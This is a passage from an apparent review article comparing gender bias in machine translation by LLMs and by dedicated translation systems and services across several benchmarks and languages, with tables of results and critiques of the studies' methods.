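TowerPlus got 87.0% of the Spanish pairs right, so in most cases it changed the noun when the pronoun changed. Its correct pairs included more typically male jobs than typically female ones in all four languages. The difference was slight except in Italian and French, where the split was about 56% to 44%. For Gemma 2, by contrast, at least 74% of the correct pairs involved typically female jobs. All three tuned models did worst in Italian, so the March results, which covered only Italian, may not hold for other languages.

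The November tests included no encoder-decoder, so mBART can only be compared with the models in those tests by using scores from two different papers. In Italian, the two models tested in both papers were Llama 2, which scored 13.1% in March and 12.9% in November, and TowerInstruct, which scored 36.7% and 33.3%. If repeating the test can change a score by about three points, GemmaX2's lead of 4.7 points over mBART is uncertain. TowerPlus's lead of almost 26 points is much too large to come from such differences.

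mBART is not the strongest dedicated competitor, however. Neither paper tested Google Translate, but Sant and colleagues' results make it possible to work out a range for its pair accuracy in Spanish. Each pair consists of one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical sentence. Google got 66.9% of the anti-stereotypical sentences right, so it cannot have got more than 66.9% of the pairs right. It got 89.8% of the stereotypical sentences right, which means that its error rates were 33.1% and 10.2%. If no pair contained two errors, the errors would spoil 43.3% of the pairs and leave 56.7% correct. Google's pair accuracy was therefore between 56.7% and 66.9%. The same calculation gives 47.4% to 58.1% for the larger NLLB-200 model in that study.

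On these figures, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus did better in Spanish than Google Translate and NLLB-200, which both did better than TowerInstruct. The calculation assumes that the studies scored translations in the same way, which is only roughly true. For Llama 2, Manna and colleagues measured 16.4%, just below the calculated range of 18.4% to 45.3%. A mismatch of a few points could matter for GemmaX2, which was at least 5 points above Google, but would hardly matter for TowerPlus, which was at least 20 points above. Google's figures date from 2024 or earlier, and the service may have improved again by the time TowerPlus appeared.

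### A commercial LLM against commercial services

Most people who translate with an LLM use a commercial product such as ChatGPT, not an open model like Llama 2. In *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, Kappl (2025) compared GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate, SYSTRAN and DeepL. Kappl translated 288 WinoMT sentences into German to use as the source text, and used German labour statistics to classify jobs as stereotypically male or female.

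German job titles usually show the person's gender. In one test sentence, "die Managerin", a female manager, fires a male cleaner. The ending "-in" marks the manager as a woman, so a system does not need to work out whom the pronoun refers to. Google Translate nevertheless used the masculine "el gerente" in its Spanish translation. The table shows gender accuracy in percent.

| From German into | Google Translate | DeepL | Best of the other three services | GPT-4o-mini |
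|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 66.8 | 83.1 | 94.1 (SYSTRAN) | 95.8 |
| French | 64.2 | 83.3 | 80.6 (SYSTRAN) | 89.4 |
| Italian | 52.0 | 61.9 | 70.9 (SYSTRAN) | 75.5 |
| Ukrainian | 46.5 | 54.7 | 48.2 (Microsoft) | 69.6 |
| Russian | 42.7 | 42.3 | 47.3 (Amazon) | 55.4 |
| Arabic | 55.2 | not offered | 59.2 (Amazon) | 83.3 |
| Hebrew | 64.5 | not offered | 65.4 (Microsoft) | 78.1 |

GPT-4o-mini came first in all seven languages. Its lead over SYSTRAN in Spanish amounted to about five sentences, but its lead in Arabic was 24 points. Its masculine and feminine scores were also closer together, never differing by more than 6.3 points, while Google Translate's differed by as much as 26.2 points in Italian.

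Part of GPT-4o-mini's lead comes from the scoring, which counted nouns as errors when its tools could not identify their gender. The alignment program had trouble with German sentence structure, and the share of unidentified nouns differed between systems. In Italian it was about 24% for DeepL and 14% for GPT-4o-mini. When Kappl leaves these nouns out, GPT-4o-mini still comes first in every language, but its average lead over DeepL in the five languages that both cover falls from 12 points to 7.

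SYSTRAN's results are a reason not to credit LLMs in general. SYSTRAN, which Kappl describes as a hybrid of rules and statistics, beat all the neural services in Spanish and Italian but was the weakest system in Ukrainian, Russian, Arabic and Hebrew. When the source noun shows the gender, a rule that turns a feminine German noun into a feminine Spanish one may be enough. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o-mini keeps gender marked on the noun, but not how well it would translate from English, where it would have to use the pronoun.

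### Clues from context and from other words

A system may also have to infer the gender from what the text says about two people. For *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) wrote such sentences in six languages whose pronouns do not show gender and scored the pronoun in the English translation. In an Indonesian example, Isabella loves sports, Ali loves music, and "dia" (he or she) wants to be a professional athlete. The expected English pronoun is "she".

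GPT-4 chose the expected pronoun 89.3% of the time. Google Translate scored 55.5%, slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing between "he" and "she". mBART scored 40.2%, and two versions of NLLB-200 scored 22% and 25%. The NLLB-200 scores are too low to come from guessing alone, and Zahraei and Emami report that systems left out up to 32% of the text in these sentences.

This is the largest advantage for an LLM in any of these tests, but the comparison favours GPT-4 because it generated 3,436 of the 3,950 English sentences in the full collection. A model may be better at recovering the kinds of connection that it tends to write. The researchers translated the sentences into the six languages with Google Translate and then corrected the translations. After training on examples from the collection, the encoder-decoder mBART came close to GPT-4 on these sentences, so the result does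 not show that encoder-decoders are incapable of such inferences.

When a text mentions only one person, the difference almost disappears. *MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024) tested translation into English with passages such as a Spanish one about a "bibliotecaria" (female librarian). The English translation has to begin with "she", although the Spanish reveals the gender only at the end of the sentence. In December 2023 the small version of NLLB-200 used the right pronouns in 98.0% of passages, compared with 99.1% for GPT-4, 97.8% for Gemini Pro, 95.9% for GPT-3.5 and 92.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. All the systems did worse on passages that required "she" than on those that required "he".

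The same small NLLB-200 model got only 57.0% on WinoMT in Italian. The result depends heavily on the task. When the text mentions only one person, the pronoun can't refer to anyone else, and English requires only a pronoun, not a feminine job title.

Robinson and colleagues also split the results by language, type of passage and gender to find where each system did worst. The lowest score was 28.6% for NLLB-200, 66.7% for GPT-4 and 14.3% for Mistral. These figures suggest that high averages can hide serious failures, for instance in languages with little digital text. But most of the lowest scores are exact sevenths (28.6% is two out of seven), so some groups may contain as few as seven passages, which is too few to rank the systems.

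Descriptions of people can mislead both LLMs and translation services. *WMT24 Test Suite* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2024) uses short scenes in which a character describes himself or herself with an adjective. In one, a "chaste secretary" speaks to a "handsome analyst", and the words "he said" show that the secretary is a man, so the adjective he uses for himself should be masculine in Spanish. The paper compares scenes where the character's gender fits the stereotype with scenes where it does not.

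GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 52.7% when the stated gender went against the stereotype. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 41.4% for an online translation service labelled ONLINE-W, and from 100% to 65.5% for Aya 23, an open LLM. These systems were among the most affected, but about half of those tested were not robust to the stereotypes. The figures exclude translations with neutral wording, so they measure how often gendered adjectives were wrong, not how often whole translations misgendered someone.

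Apart from stereotyping, some systems tended to make one speaker in these dialogues a man and the other a woman, so they made more errors when two men or two women were talking. Others tended to give both speakers the same gender. Errors were also more likely when the adjective came before the words that identified the person. A wrong choice early in a dialogue often led to the same wrong choice later, which single-sentence tests like WinoMT cannot show.

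### Differences besides the type of system

None of these studies compares an LLM with a dedicated model of the same size and age, trained on the same texts. The small NLLB-200, which Meta released in 2022, has 600 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as Llama 2. TowerPlus is 15 times as large as the small NLLB-200 and several years newer. Its high scores show that a recent LLM can handle stated gender well, but a new encoder-decoder of the same size might do so too.

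Size alone does not help much, though. Llama 2 scored 13.1% on the Italian pairs, while the smaller NLLB-200 scored 30.2%. Gemma 2, a newer and larger base model, was slightly worse than Llama 2 in Italian and French and slightly better in Spanish and German.

Training for translation coincides with much larger differences. TowerPlus scored 54 points higher than Gemma 2 in Italian and 67 points higher in Spanish. General instruction tuning had no such effect in the Barcelona tests. Llama 2's chat version, which Meta had tuned to follow instructions, scored 53.3% on WinoMT in Spanish, and the base version scored 53.1%. Results for base LLMs are therefore a poor guide to LLMs trained for translation, and knowing that a model is "instruction-tuned" is not enough to predict its score.

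The prompts also differ. Sant and colleagues gave the LLMs five example translations, while Manna and colleagues gave none. The examples probably made little difference for Llama 2, since its pair accuracy in Spanish without them was close to the bottom of the range implied by the Barcelona results. But a prompt designed to get gender right can make a large difference. One that Sant and colleagues tried raised the chat version to 65.0% in Spanish. The dedicated models took no such instructions, so the benchmarks compare them with LLMs given default prompts.

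Another uncertainty is that developers may have included sentences from public test sets, or similar ones, in training data, deliberately or not. WinoMT, for example, has been online since 2019. Robinson and colleagues used newly generated passages partly to avoid this problem.

*MT-GenEval* (2022), which presents another test set for stated gender, found that the general quality of a translation was also correlated with the person's gender, separately from whether the translation got that gender right. The test set includes cases where the clue to gender is in a neighbouring sentence, which WinoMT does not cover.

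Published results on WinoMT and MT-GenEval do not cover the latest leading commercial LLMs; the newest commercial LLM in these comparisons is GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. Murillo and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside NLLB and Google Translate in 2026, but mainly on sentences that leave the gender open. In the ChatGPT translations of July 2026, the housekeeper stayed feminine despite the "he", so newer systems can still make this error, but one pair of sentences is not enough to estimate how often they do.

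## Tests on sentences that leave the gender open

When a text leaves a person's gender open, bias appears only as a pattern across many translations. In March 2026, Murillo and colleagues looked for such patterns in 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2, NLLB-200 and Google Translate. The systems translated from Basque, where pronouns and most job titles have no gender, into Spanish and French, where they usually need one.

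### Fifteen systems from Basque into Spanish and French

The Basque test is adapted from WinoMT. GPT-4o translated the English sentences into Basque, and the researchers corrected the translations by hand and replaced details such as currencies and emergency numbers with local ones. English sentences that differed only in "he" or "she" became identical in Basque, so the researchers removed the duplicates. The final test has 1,827 sentences and a glossary of 78 occupations.

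Every system then translated the sentences into Spanish, and all except a Basque-Spanish model from the HiTZ Center, the researchers' own group, also translated them into French. Claude Sonnet 4 extracted each occupation and its article from the translations. The researchers read the gender from the article or, where the article doesn't show it, from the ending, as in the French "l'administrateur" (masculine) and "l'administratrice" (feminine). Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the systems tested, but this matters less than if it had rated the translations, because it only had to copy out job titles.

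For each occupation, Murillo and colleagues compared the shares of masculine and feminine forms with the shares of men and women in the job. The employment figures are from July 2025 and come from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service. Lanbide's job categories differ from those in the glossary, so the researchers picked the closest category for each occupation by hand. Some of the employment figures may therefore describe a slightly different job.

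All the systems favoured masculine forms in both target languages. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine, and their rate of feminine forms was only slightly above the real share of women. In ten cases a system produced feminine forms more than twice as often as the employment figures would predict, but most of these cases came from mistranslations or ambiguous words. For example, MADLAD-400, a dedicated model from Google, often translated "ertzain", a Basque police officer, as "la Ertzaintza", the police force, whose name is feminine.

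The most extreme case was the housekeeper. Its GRAPE score of 23.4 in Spanish implies that about 85% of the forms were masculine, but 96.5% of housekeepers are women. The same calculation gives about 98% for tailors, 95% for hairdressers and 93% for receptionists, although women hold between 86% and 93% of those jobs. The percentages of masculine forms are approximate because at least one published score is slightly higher than the maximum possible. For housekeepers in Spanish, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Elia (a translation service for Basque) were furthest from the real figures. GPT-5, NLLB-200 and the larger version of Latxa (an LLM adapted to Basque) were closer.

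Murillo and colleagues also calculated the correlation, across all the occupations, between each system's share of feminine forms and the share of women employed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two shares rise in exact proportion, and 0 would mean that there is no such relationship.

| System | Type | Correlation, Spanish | Correlation, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | General LLM | 0.487 | 0.424 |
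| NLLB-200 (3.3 billion parameters) | Dedicated model | 0.440 | 0.430 |
| Latxa 70B | General LLM, adapted to Basque | 0.409 | 0.352 |
| Google Translate | Service | 0.390 | 0.359 |
| MADLAD-400 | Dedicated model | 0.385 | 0.195 |
| HiTZ model | Dedicated model | 0.369 | not offered |
| Batua | Service | 0.320 | 0.280 |
| Itzuli | Service | 0.284 | 0.258 |
| SalamandraTA | LLM, tuned for translation | 0.276 | 0.354 |
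| Latxa 8B | General LLM, adapted to Basque | 0.270 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General LLM | 0.259 | 0.275 |
| Elia | Service | 0.246 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General LLM | 0.215 | 0.254 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General LLM | 0.191 | 0.166 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General LLM | 0.066 | 0.158 |

In Spanish, LLMs have both the highest and the lowest score, with the dedicated models and the services in between, so the order does not follow the type of system. Murillo and colleagues suggest that systems trained for translation correlate better than general-purpose ones, but they classify GPT-5 as trained for translation here and as a general-purpose LLM elsewhere in the paper. SalamandraTA, which its developers did tune for translation, scored below GPT-5 and Latxa 70B in Spanish.

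Small differences in this table mean little, because a correlation over 78 occupations is imprecise. Google Translate's Spanish score of 0.390 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.18 to 0.56 by the standard formula. Every other Spanish score except Llama 3.1 8B's falls within that range.

### Why a higher correlation can mean more stereotyping

A correlation measures whether feminine forms become more common as the share of women in a job rises. It doesn't measure how common those forms are overall, or how much their frequency differs between men's and women's jobs. The table shows five invented systems that translate three job titles, for jobs in which women make up 90%, 50% and 10% of workers.

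| What the system does | Feminine forms in the three jobs | Correlation with employment |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the workforce | 90%, 50%, 10% | 1 |
| Exaggerates the differences | 100%, 50%, 0% | 1 |
| Writes mostly masculine forms | 20%, 12%, 4% | 1 |
| Splits every job evenly | 50%, 50%, 50% | Cannot be calculated |
| Always writes masculine forms | 0%, 0%, 0% | Cannot be calculated |

Three very different systems get a perfect correlation. One of them never writes a feminine form for the job that is 10% female, and another uses masculine forms for most workers in a job that is 90% female. The system that treats men and women equally in every job gets no score, because a correlation can't be calculated without variation.

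GPT-5's correlation of 0.487 may reflect real patterns in Basque working life, or it may show that the model has learned the association between certain jobs and women more thoroughly than Claude Sonnet 4 has, or both. Claude's low correlation does not suggest that it is fairer, because it was among the systems that most favoured masculine forms for housekeepers.

How far the two ideals conflict depends on the job. If a system uses feminine forms for 15% of housekeepers, raising that share to 50% brings it closer to both an even split and the actual workforce. Raising it beyond 50% still improves the match with the workforce but moves away from an even split. In a job where 10% of workers are women, the conflict starts at 10%, because any further increase moves towards an even split but away from the workforce. Most systems use too many masculine forms by either standard, so they could at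 first improve on both, mainly in jobs that women dominate.

The association that raises a system's score on this test may also cause errors when the text specifies the gender. It could explain why ChatGPT kept the housekeeper feminine despite the "he", although one example is not enough to confirm this.

It is also unclear whether the genders that systems choose reflect the actual workforce or only people's ideas about it. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compared translations from English into French and Greek with employment data and with ratings of how masculine or feminine people considered each occupation. The translations correlated slightly but consistently more with the ratings than with the employment data. The ratings date from 1975 and cover only 129 occupations, so this is weak evidence about stereotypes today, but the result is what one would expect if the systems had learned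 from older texts.

Stereotypes do not fully explain the systems' choice of gender either. Most of the systems in that study used the masculine for administrative and specialized secretaries in more than 80% of their French translations, although women held more than 90% of these jobs in France in 2023.

### Llama before and after training on Basque

The Basque study includes Meta's Llama 3.1 and Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 that the HiTZ Center adapted to Basque, each with 8 and 70 billion parameters. These form two pairs of models with the same size and design, which allow a closer comparison than most.

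Training on Basque raised the correlation with employment for both model sizes and in both languages. In Spanish it rose from 0.066 to 0.270 for the small model and from 0.215 to 0.409 for the large one. In French it rose from 0.158 to 0.311 for the small model and from 0.254 to 0.352 for the large one. The small Latxa had a higher correlation than the large Llama in both languages, so training on Basque raised it at least as much as a ninefold increase in size did.

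Murillo and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to a language can make it more sensitive to gender patterns where that language is spoken. A simpler explanation may be that the adapted model understands more Basque job titles. A model cannot apply a fact or a stereotype about a job it has not recognized, so better comprehension alone could raise the correlation, even if the model has learned nothing about work in the Basque Country. Under either explanation, the higher score does not show that Latxa treats men and women more equally.

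The researchers also tested whether the quality of translations into Basque depends on the gender in the source. They took 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences from FLORES+, a collection of texts from sources such as Wikinews and Wikivoyage, and prepared a masculine and a feminine version of each. They translated both versions with all 15 systems and used two standard measures to compare the results with reference translations.

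Most differences were small. Of the 60 comparisons (15 systems, two source languages and two measures), five were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. Batua did better on masculine Spanish sentences by both measures. NLLB-200 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better on the feminine versions of English sentences by one measure. The clearest pattern was in Spanish sentences that used a masculine plural for a mixed or unspecified group, such as "los investigadores" (the researchers). NLLB-200, Itzuli and Elia translated these better than the versions with "las investigadoras", perhaps because the masculine plural is much more common in Spanish texts.

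### From English into languages with grammatical gender

Basque is a small language, and several of the systems in that study were built for it. Comparisons that start from English cover fewer systems but more widely used language pairs.

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues had six systems translate their 9,805 short texts into French and Greek. In their GRAPE scores against an even split, 0 means 50% masculine forms and 1 means 100%, so the scores convert directly into percentages. The table gives the share of masculine forms among the gendered translations, for all occupations and for those that people rated as feminine.

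| System | Type | French, all jobs | French, "feminine" jobs | Greek, all jobs | Greek, "feminine" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100 | Dedicated model | 97% | 71% | 97.5% | 67% |
| Google Translate | Service | 96% | 54.5% | 98.5% | 73% |
| NLLB-200, small | Dedicated model | 96% | 53.5% | 95.5% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLM | 93.5% | 38.5% | 96% | 48% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | LLM | 93% | 45.5% | 89% | 39% |
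| NLLB-200, larger | Dedicated model | 83% | 40.5% | 79% | 57% |

The two LLMs used somewhat more feminine forms than Google Translate, but the difference was clearest for jobs with a feminine stereotype. For jobs that people rated as neutral, Claude still used masculine forms in 93% of its gendered French translations. The larger NLLB-200 had the lowest share of masculine forms overall. Its share was also the lowest for stereotypically male jobs, so following feminine stereotypes cannot fully explain the difference.

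The systems also rarely varied the gender they gave an occupation. On average, they gave the same gender to more than 80% of the translations in 374 of the 436 occupational groups, and to all of them in 293. Only about 30 groups had a fairly even mix. The type of text (news report, conversation or story) rarely mattered. A system that gives each job a single gender comes closest to the employment figures when it always uses the majority gender, which is a form of stereotyping.

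In *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) used much simpler sentences and checked the translations by hand. They chose 30 occupations from US labour statistics: ten held mostly by women, ten mostly by men and ten fairly mixed. They put each into a sentence such as "The assistant finished the work". Adding 15 adjectives one at a time gave another 450 sentences. DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and EuroLLM 9B translated them in February and March 2025.

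In translations into Greek, German and Spanish, GPT-4o used masculine forms 76.7% of the time on average, compared with 71.3% for Google Translate, 70.3% for DeepL and 65.7% for EuroLLM. EuroLLM's figure is low partly because the researchers counted mistranslations separately, so it is not good evidence of less bias.

These percentages are lower than those of Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues largely because a third of the occupations were held mostly by women. The male-dominated and mixed occupations were translated as masculine about nine times in ten, whatever the adjective. Nearly all the variation was in the ten female-dominated occupations, where GPT-4o used masculine forms more often than the other systems. In those occupations, a masculine translation was less likely with adjectives often used to describe women in texts, such as "shy" and "pleasant".

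In Dutch, by contrast, all four systems produced mostly neutral translations, from 60% for EuroLLM to 75% for GPT-4o. Many Dutch job titles have no common feminine form, and the researchers counted a noun as neutral if the main Dutch dictionary lists it for people of any gender. GPT-4o labelled most of the same translations masculine when the researchers used it as an annotator. A study that relied on an LLM for its labels could therefore have reported a strong masculine bias in Dutch where the human annotators saw none.

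Hackenbuchner and colleagues also wrote 30 sentences with "their", such as "The assistant finished their work", and counted a masculine or feminine translation as wrong. In Greek, German and Spanish, no system produced neutral wording in more than 7% of cases. DeepL and Google Translate sometimes treated "their" as plural, so that one firefighter became several in German. In Dutch, GPT-4o kept 70% of the sentences neutral, compared with 17% for EuroLLM, 7% for DeepL and none for Google Translate. DeepL and Google Translate often added "his" or "her", even though they had mostly translated the plain sentences neutrally. GPT-4o had a clear advantage, but only in Dutch and on 30 sentences.

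When the researchers asked GPT-4o for every possible gender alternative, it gave an average of 2.4 translations per sentence in Greek and 3.8 in German, with masculine and feminine forms about equally common in both. GPT-4o can therefore write feminine forms, so inability does not explain why it uses masculine ones by default. EuroLLM mostly failed to produce usable answers to the same request.

Handmade sentences like these contain little context. *Explaining GAND* (Hackenbuchner et al., 2026) introduces a collection of ambiguous English sentences from natural text and analyses which source words influence the gender in the translation.

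*ConGA*, from March 2026, also uses natural language. It compares TowerInstruct, the 7-billion-parameter LLM tuned for translation, with mBART, a dedicated encoder-decoder system, on sentences from TED talks. The paper sometimes calls both of them LLMs. A linguist marked every reference to a person in the English sentences as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, then marked the gender in each Italian translation.

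TowerInstruct and mBART each assigned a gender to 250 people whose gender was ambiguous. TowerInstruct's translations were masculine in 215 cases (86%) and feminine in 35, while mBART's were masculine in 221 (88%) and feminine in 29. The difference of six cases is too small to rank the systems. Manna and colleagues measured a lower masculine share for TowerInstruct, about 75%, on WinoMT-style sentences with "they", so results from lists of occupations may not carry over to ordinary speech.

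Many of the ambiguous references were "I" or "you", which Italian often drops, so the gender appears only in an adjective or participle. One example is "you're still dry, you're just being nice". TowerInstruct used the feminine "asciutta" for "dry" and the masculine "bravo" for "nice", which gave the same person two genders. mBART used the masculine "secco" for "dry" and avoided a gendered word in the other half.

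The two models differed more when the English did state the gender. Among the women whose gender was visible in the Italian, TowerInstruct got 104 right and 8 wrong, while mBART got 88 right and 25 wrong. Neither made more than two errors with men. TowerInstruct was better at using gender cues in the text, but it had nearly the same masculine default as mBART when the text gave none. Only one person annotated the translations for these counts, and the paper's low precision and recall figures are hard to interpret because dropping a pronoun or giving an ambiguous person a gender also lowers them.

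### Choosing between "he" and "she" in English

When a system translates into English, it usually has to choose a gender only for pronouns. Zahraei and Emami included 2,383 sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, a man or a woman. They used six source languages without gendered pronouns: Persian, Turkish, Indonesian, Finnish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. In one Turkish example, Sally and Adam are rivals, and one of them, referred to only by the pronoun "o", runs faster. GPT-4, Google Translate and mBART all translated "o" as "he".

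Such a choice leads the reader to believe that Adam is faster than Sally, which the Turkish leaves open, whereas a pronoun for an unnamed worker adds only a gender. The table gives the pronouns in the 1,593 sentences where a stereotype might affect the choice.

| System | Type | "He" | "She" | "They" | "One" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | Service | 75.3% | 19.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| NLLB-200, larger | Dedicated model | 67.5% | 27.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
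| GPT-4 | LLM | 60.2% | 22.3% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | Dedicated model | 57.4% | 27.3% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| mBART | Dedicated model | 51.1% | 38.9% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| NLLB-200, small | Dedicated model | 47.2% | 46.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

GPT-4 used "he" less often than Google Translate, mainly because it sometimes wrote "they". When it chose between "he" and "she", it chose "he" 73% of the time, compared with 79% for Google Translate. The small NLLB-200 used "he" and "she" almost equally often, but it did very badly on the sentences where context settles the pronoun, so its balance may reflect weak understanding more than fairness.

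Zahraei and Emami accept only "one" as correct in these sentences, as in "One runs faster", and every system scored close to zero by that standard. "They" is a poor alternative here because a reader would probably take it to mean both people. Rewording the sentence would often be the best solution, but a test that only looks for particular pronouns is poorly suited to detecting it.

The results for Google Translate and GPT-4 varied by topic. In sentences about leadership, such as running a company, Google used "he" 5.9 times as often as "she", and GPT-4 used it 4.3 times as often. For traits and activities that people associate with women, such as kindness or baking, "he" was still more common, but the ratios fell to 2.8 for Google and 1.5 for GPT-4. Both systems thus combined a masculine default with stereotyping. GPT-4's default was weaker, but its choices depended more on the topic. Its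 ratio was about three times as high for leadership as for the topics associated with women, while Google's was about twice as high.

Google often wrote "he" even where the context called for "she". In the sentences where the text determines the pronoun, the correct answers were split almost evenly, but Google wrote "he" in 85% of cases and "she" in 12%. GPT-4 wrote "he" in 54% and "she" in 44%, close to the correct balance. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and the researchers published their results in 2025, so the tests did not cover either company's current systems.

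Zahraei and Emami then trained mBART on 1,810 of their own sentences, expanded to 5,430 by rewording. In the test sentences where a stereotype might affect the choice, mBART's share of gender-neutral pronouns rose from 0.7% to 93.4%, while GPT-4's share was 2.5%. An encoder-decoder such as mBART can therefore learn to leave the gender open without any prompt. However, the test sentences had the same structure as the training sentences, with two people and one pronoun. On general texts, the trained model's score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, fell in all six languages.

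## Side-by-side readings of public translation services and chatbots

Most tests so far have used programs to identify gender in thousands of translations. A few researchers have instead entered a small number of sentences into products such as Google Translate and ChatGPT and read the results themselves. A human reader can notice things that automatic scoring misses, such as a less respectful pronoun or a misleading note under a translation. These comparisons also most closely resemble the choice an ordinary user makes between two websites.

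### ChatGPT in 2023

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, ran one of the first such tests, mainly on Bengali. Bengali pronouns do not show gender, so "সে" (pronounced "shey") can mean "he", "she" or singular "they". The researchers put 50 common occupations from US labour statistics into a sentence meaning "They are a ..." and asked the free version of ChatGPT to translate each one into English. They repeated this on ten days, with a day's gap each time. Native speakers helped them write the same sentences in five other languages, and they tested those sentences only once.

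| From | "He" | "She" | "He/she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 29 | 11 | 6 |
| Farsi | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| Malay | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Tagalog | 39 | 9 | 2 |
| Thai | 35 | 13 | 2 |
| Turkish | 39 | 8 | 3 |

The Bengali row adds up to 46 because the pronoun for janitor, chef, nutritionist and salesperson changed between days. In every language, the pronoun was "he" for doctors and engineers and "she" for nurses and therapists. ChatGPT never used "they", the translation Ghosh and Caliskan consider correct.

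They also wrote 64 Bengali texts about a person who gets up, does something and goes to work. If the person cooked, cleaned or read a book, ChatGPT used "she" for all eight occupations, including doctor. With the other activities, the pronoun depended on the occupation. Vanmassenhove saw the opposite result for reading in Google Translate, which used "he" for the person who reads.

When translating "They are a doctor" from English into Bengali, ChatGPT used a plural pronoun for "they". It did this for all 50 occupations on all ten days, which made the sentences ungrammatical. In a test of ten occupations that have separate masculine and feminine nouns in Bengali, ChatGPT always chose the right noun when the English sentence used "he" or "she". All of these translations would count as correct on a gender accuracy score, even though ChatGPT used "তিনি" ("tini"), a pronoun for respected people,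 for the men and the ordinary "সে" for the women.

Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that ChatGPT has the same biases as Google Translate and Microsoft's translator. However, they only compared ChatGPT's results with earlier findings and did not run their sentences through either service. In 2018 Prates and colleagues found five times as many masculine as feminine pronouns in Google's translations. For ChatGPT the ratio across all six languages is 3.7 to 1 (219 occupations to 59). The lower ratio is not evidence of progress, because the two studies used different sets of occupations and mostly different languages.

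Google may even have been ahead of ChatGPT for Turkish. According to Neowin's *Google Translate now offers translations for both genders*, when Google's paired feminine and masculine translations launched in 2018, they covered whole sentences only from Turkish into English. ChatGPT chose a single pronoun for 47 of the 50 Turkish sentences.

### Greek sentences that state the gender

Gkovedarou, Daems and De Bruyne (2025) directly compared Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4o in *Gender Bias in English-to-Greek Machine Translation*. They wrote six versions of a sentence for each of 40 occupations, half held mostly by men in the United States and half mostly by women. "The assistant finished the work" leaves the gender open, as do two versions that add an adjective such as "eminent" or "sassy". Two others specify the gender with "his work" or "her work", and the last uses "their work". They labelled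 all 240 translations from each system by hand.

The table shows how many translations had the right gender when the English stated it, out of 20 in each cell.

| Person in the sentence | Google Translate | DeepL | GPT-4o, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a typically male job | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Man in a typically female job | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Woman in a typically female job | 17 | 20 | 20 |
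| Woman in a typically male job | 9 | 20 | 18 |

Most of Google Translate's errors involved women in typically male jobs. It often combined a masculine noun with "her", as if a male farmer had finished a woman's work. In one case it translated "construction worker" as "η οικοδομή", a feminine noun that means "the building". DeepL's only error was to turn a housekeeper who finished "his" work into a woman in Greek. ChatGPT made the same mistake in Italian in July 2026.

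When a sentence stated the person's gender, GPT-4o did clearly better than Google Translate and about as well as DeepL. It got two of the 40 sentences about women wrong (a sheriff and a farmer), while DeepL got none wrong. If the two systems were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would still occur about half the time. GPT-4o also had an advantage, because its prompt contained a rule to follow the stated gender and an example with "his", while the services received only the sentence.

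An earlier test had already shown that the services differ among themselves. Piazzolla, Savoldi and Bentivogli (2023), in *Good, but not always Fair*, translated the TED-talk sentences of MuST-SHE with Google Translate, DeepL and ModernMT in November 2022. DeepL had the highest gender accuracy in all three target languages, with 76.3% in Spanish, 73.4% in French and 77.4% in Italian. Google scored 73.4%, 72.5% and 71.3%. (These figures include sentences without any clue to the gender, so they are lower than those of Sant and colleagues.)

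Whether a chatbot looks better than translation services can depend on which service the researchers choose, as it did in Kappl's tests from German into Spanish.

### Greek sentences that leave the gender open

Of the 240 English sentences in the Greek test, 160 do not state whether the person is a man or a woman. Gkovedarou and colleagues counted the following results for the two services.

| Result | Google Translate | DeepL |
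|---|---|---|
| Masculine only | 119 | 113 |
| Feminine only | 13 | 21 |
| More than one version | 0 | 20 |
| Error | 28 | 6 |

All the feminine translations were for typically female jobs. Even for those jobs, most translations were masculine (53 of 80 from Google and 44 of 80 from DeepL). Both services thus defaulted to the masculine and followed stereotypes, as they did in the larger tests.

Most of Google's errors came from the sentences with "their". It treated the word as plural, so its translation had a male guard finishing other people's work. DeepL's few errors came from the same group of sentences. ChatGPT had made a similar mistake with "they" in Bengali, so both kinds of system can misread the singular "they".

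Counting the errors in the total lowers the masculine share. Among translations with a single, correctly formed gender, 90% of Google's and 84% of DeepL's were masculine. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found 98.5% for Google in Greek, using a much wider range of occupations and more varied texts. The choice of test sentences can thus change a product's result by more than the difference between two products.

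The prompt in this test told GPT-4o to give several versions whenever the gender was open, so the test does not show what GPT-4o does by default. Hackenbuchner and colleagues measured its default behavior with very similar sentences and found that it used masculine forms slightly more often on average than the two services.

Oprea (2025), in *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT*, came to a similar conclusion about ChatGPT. The study found a recurrent masculine default in both Google Translate and ChatGPT, which varied with the target language and the type of sentence. Oprea hand-coded translations of 175 constructed sentences across five target languages. The sentences included job titles, descriptions with adjectives and words associated with prestige, and some were from a language without gendered pronouns.

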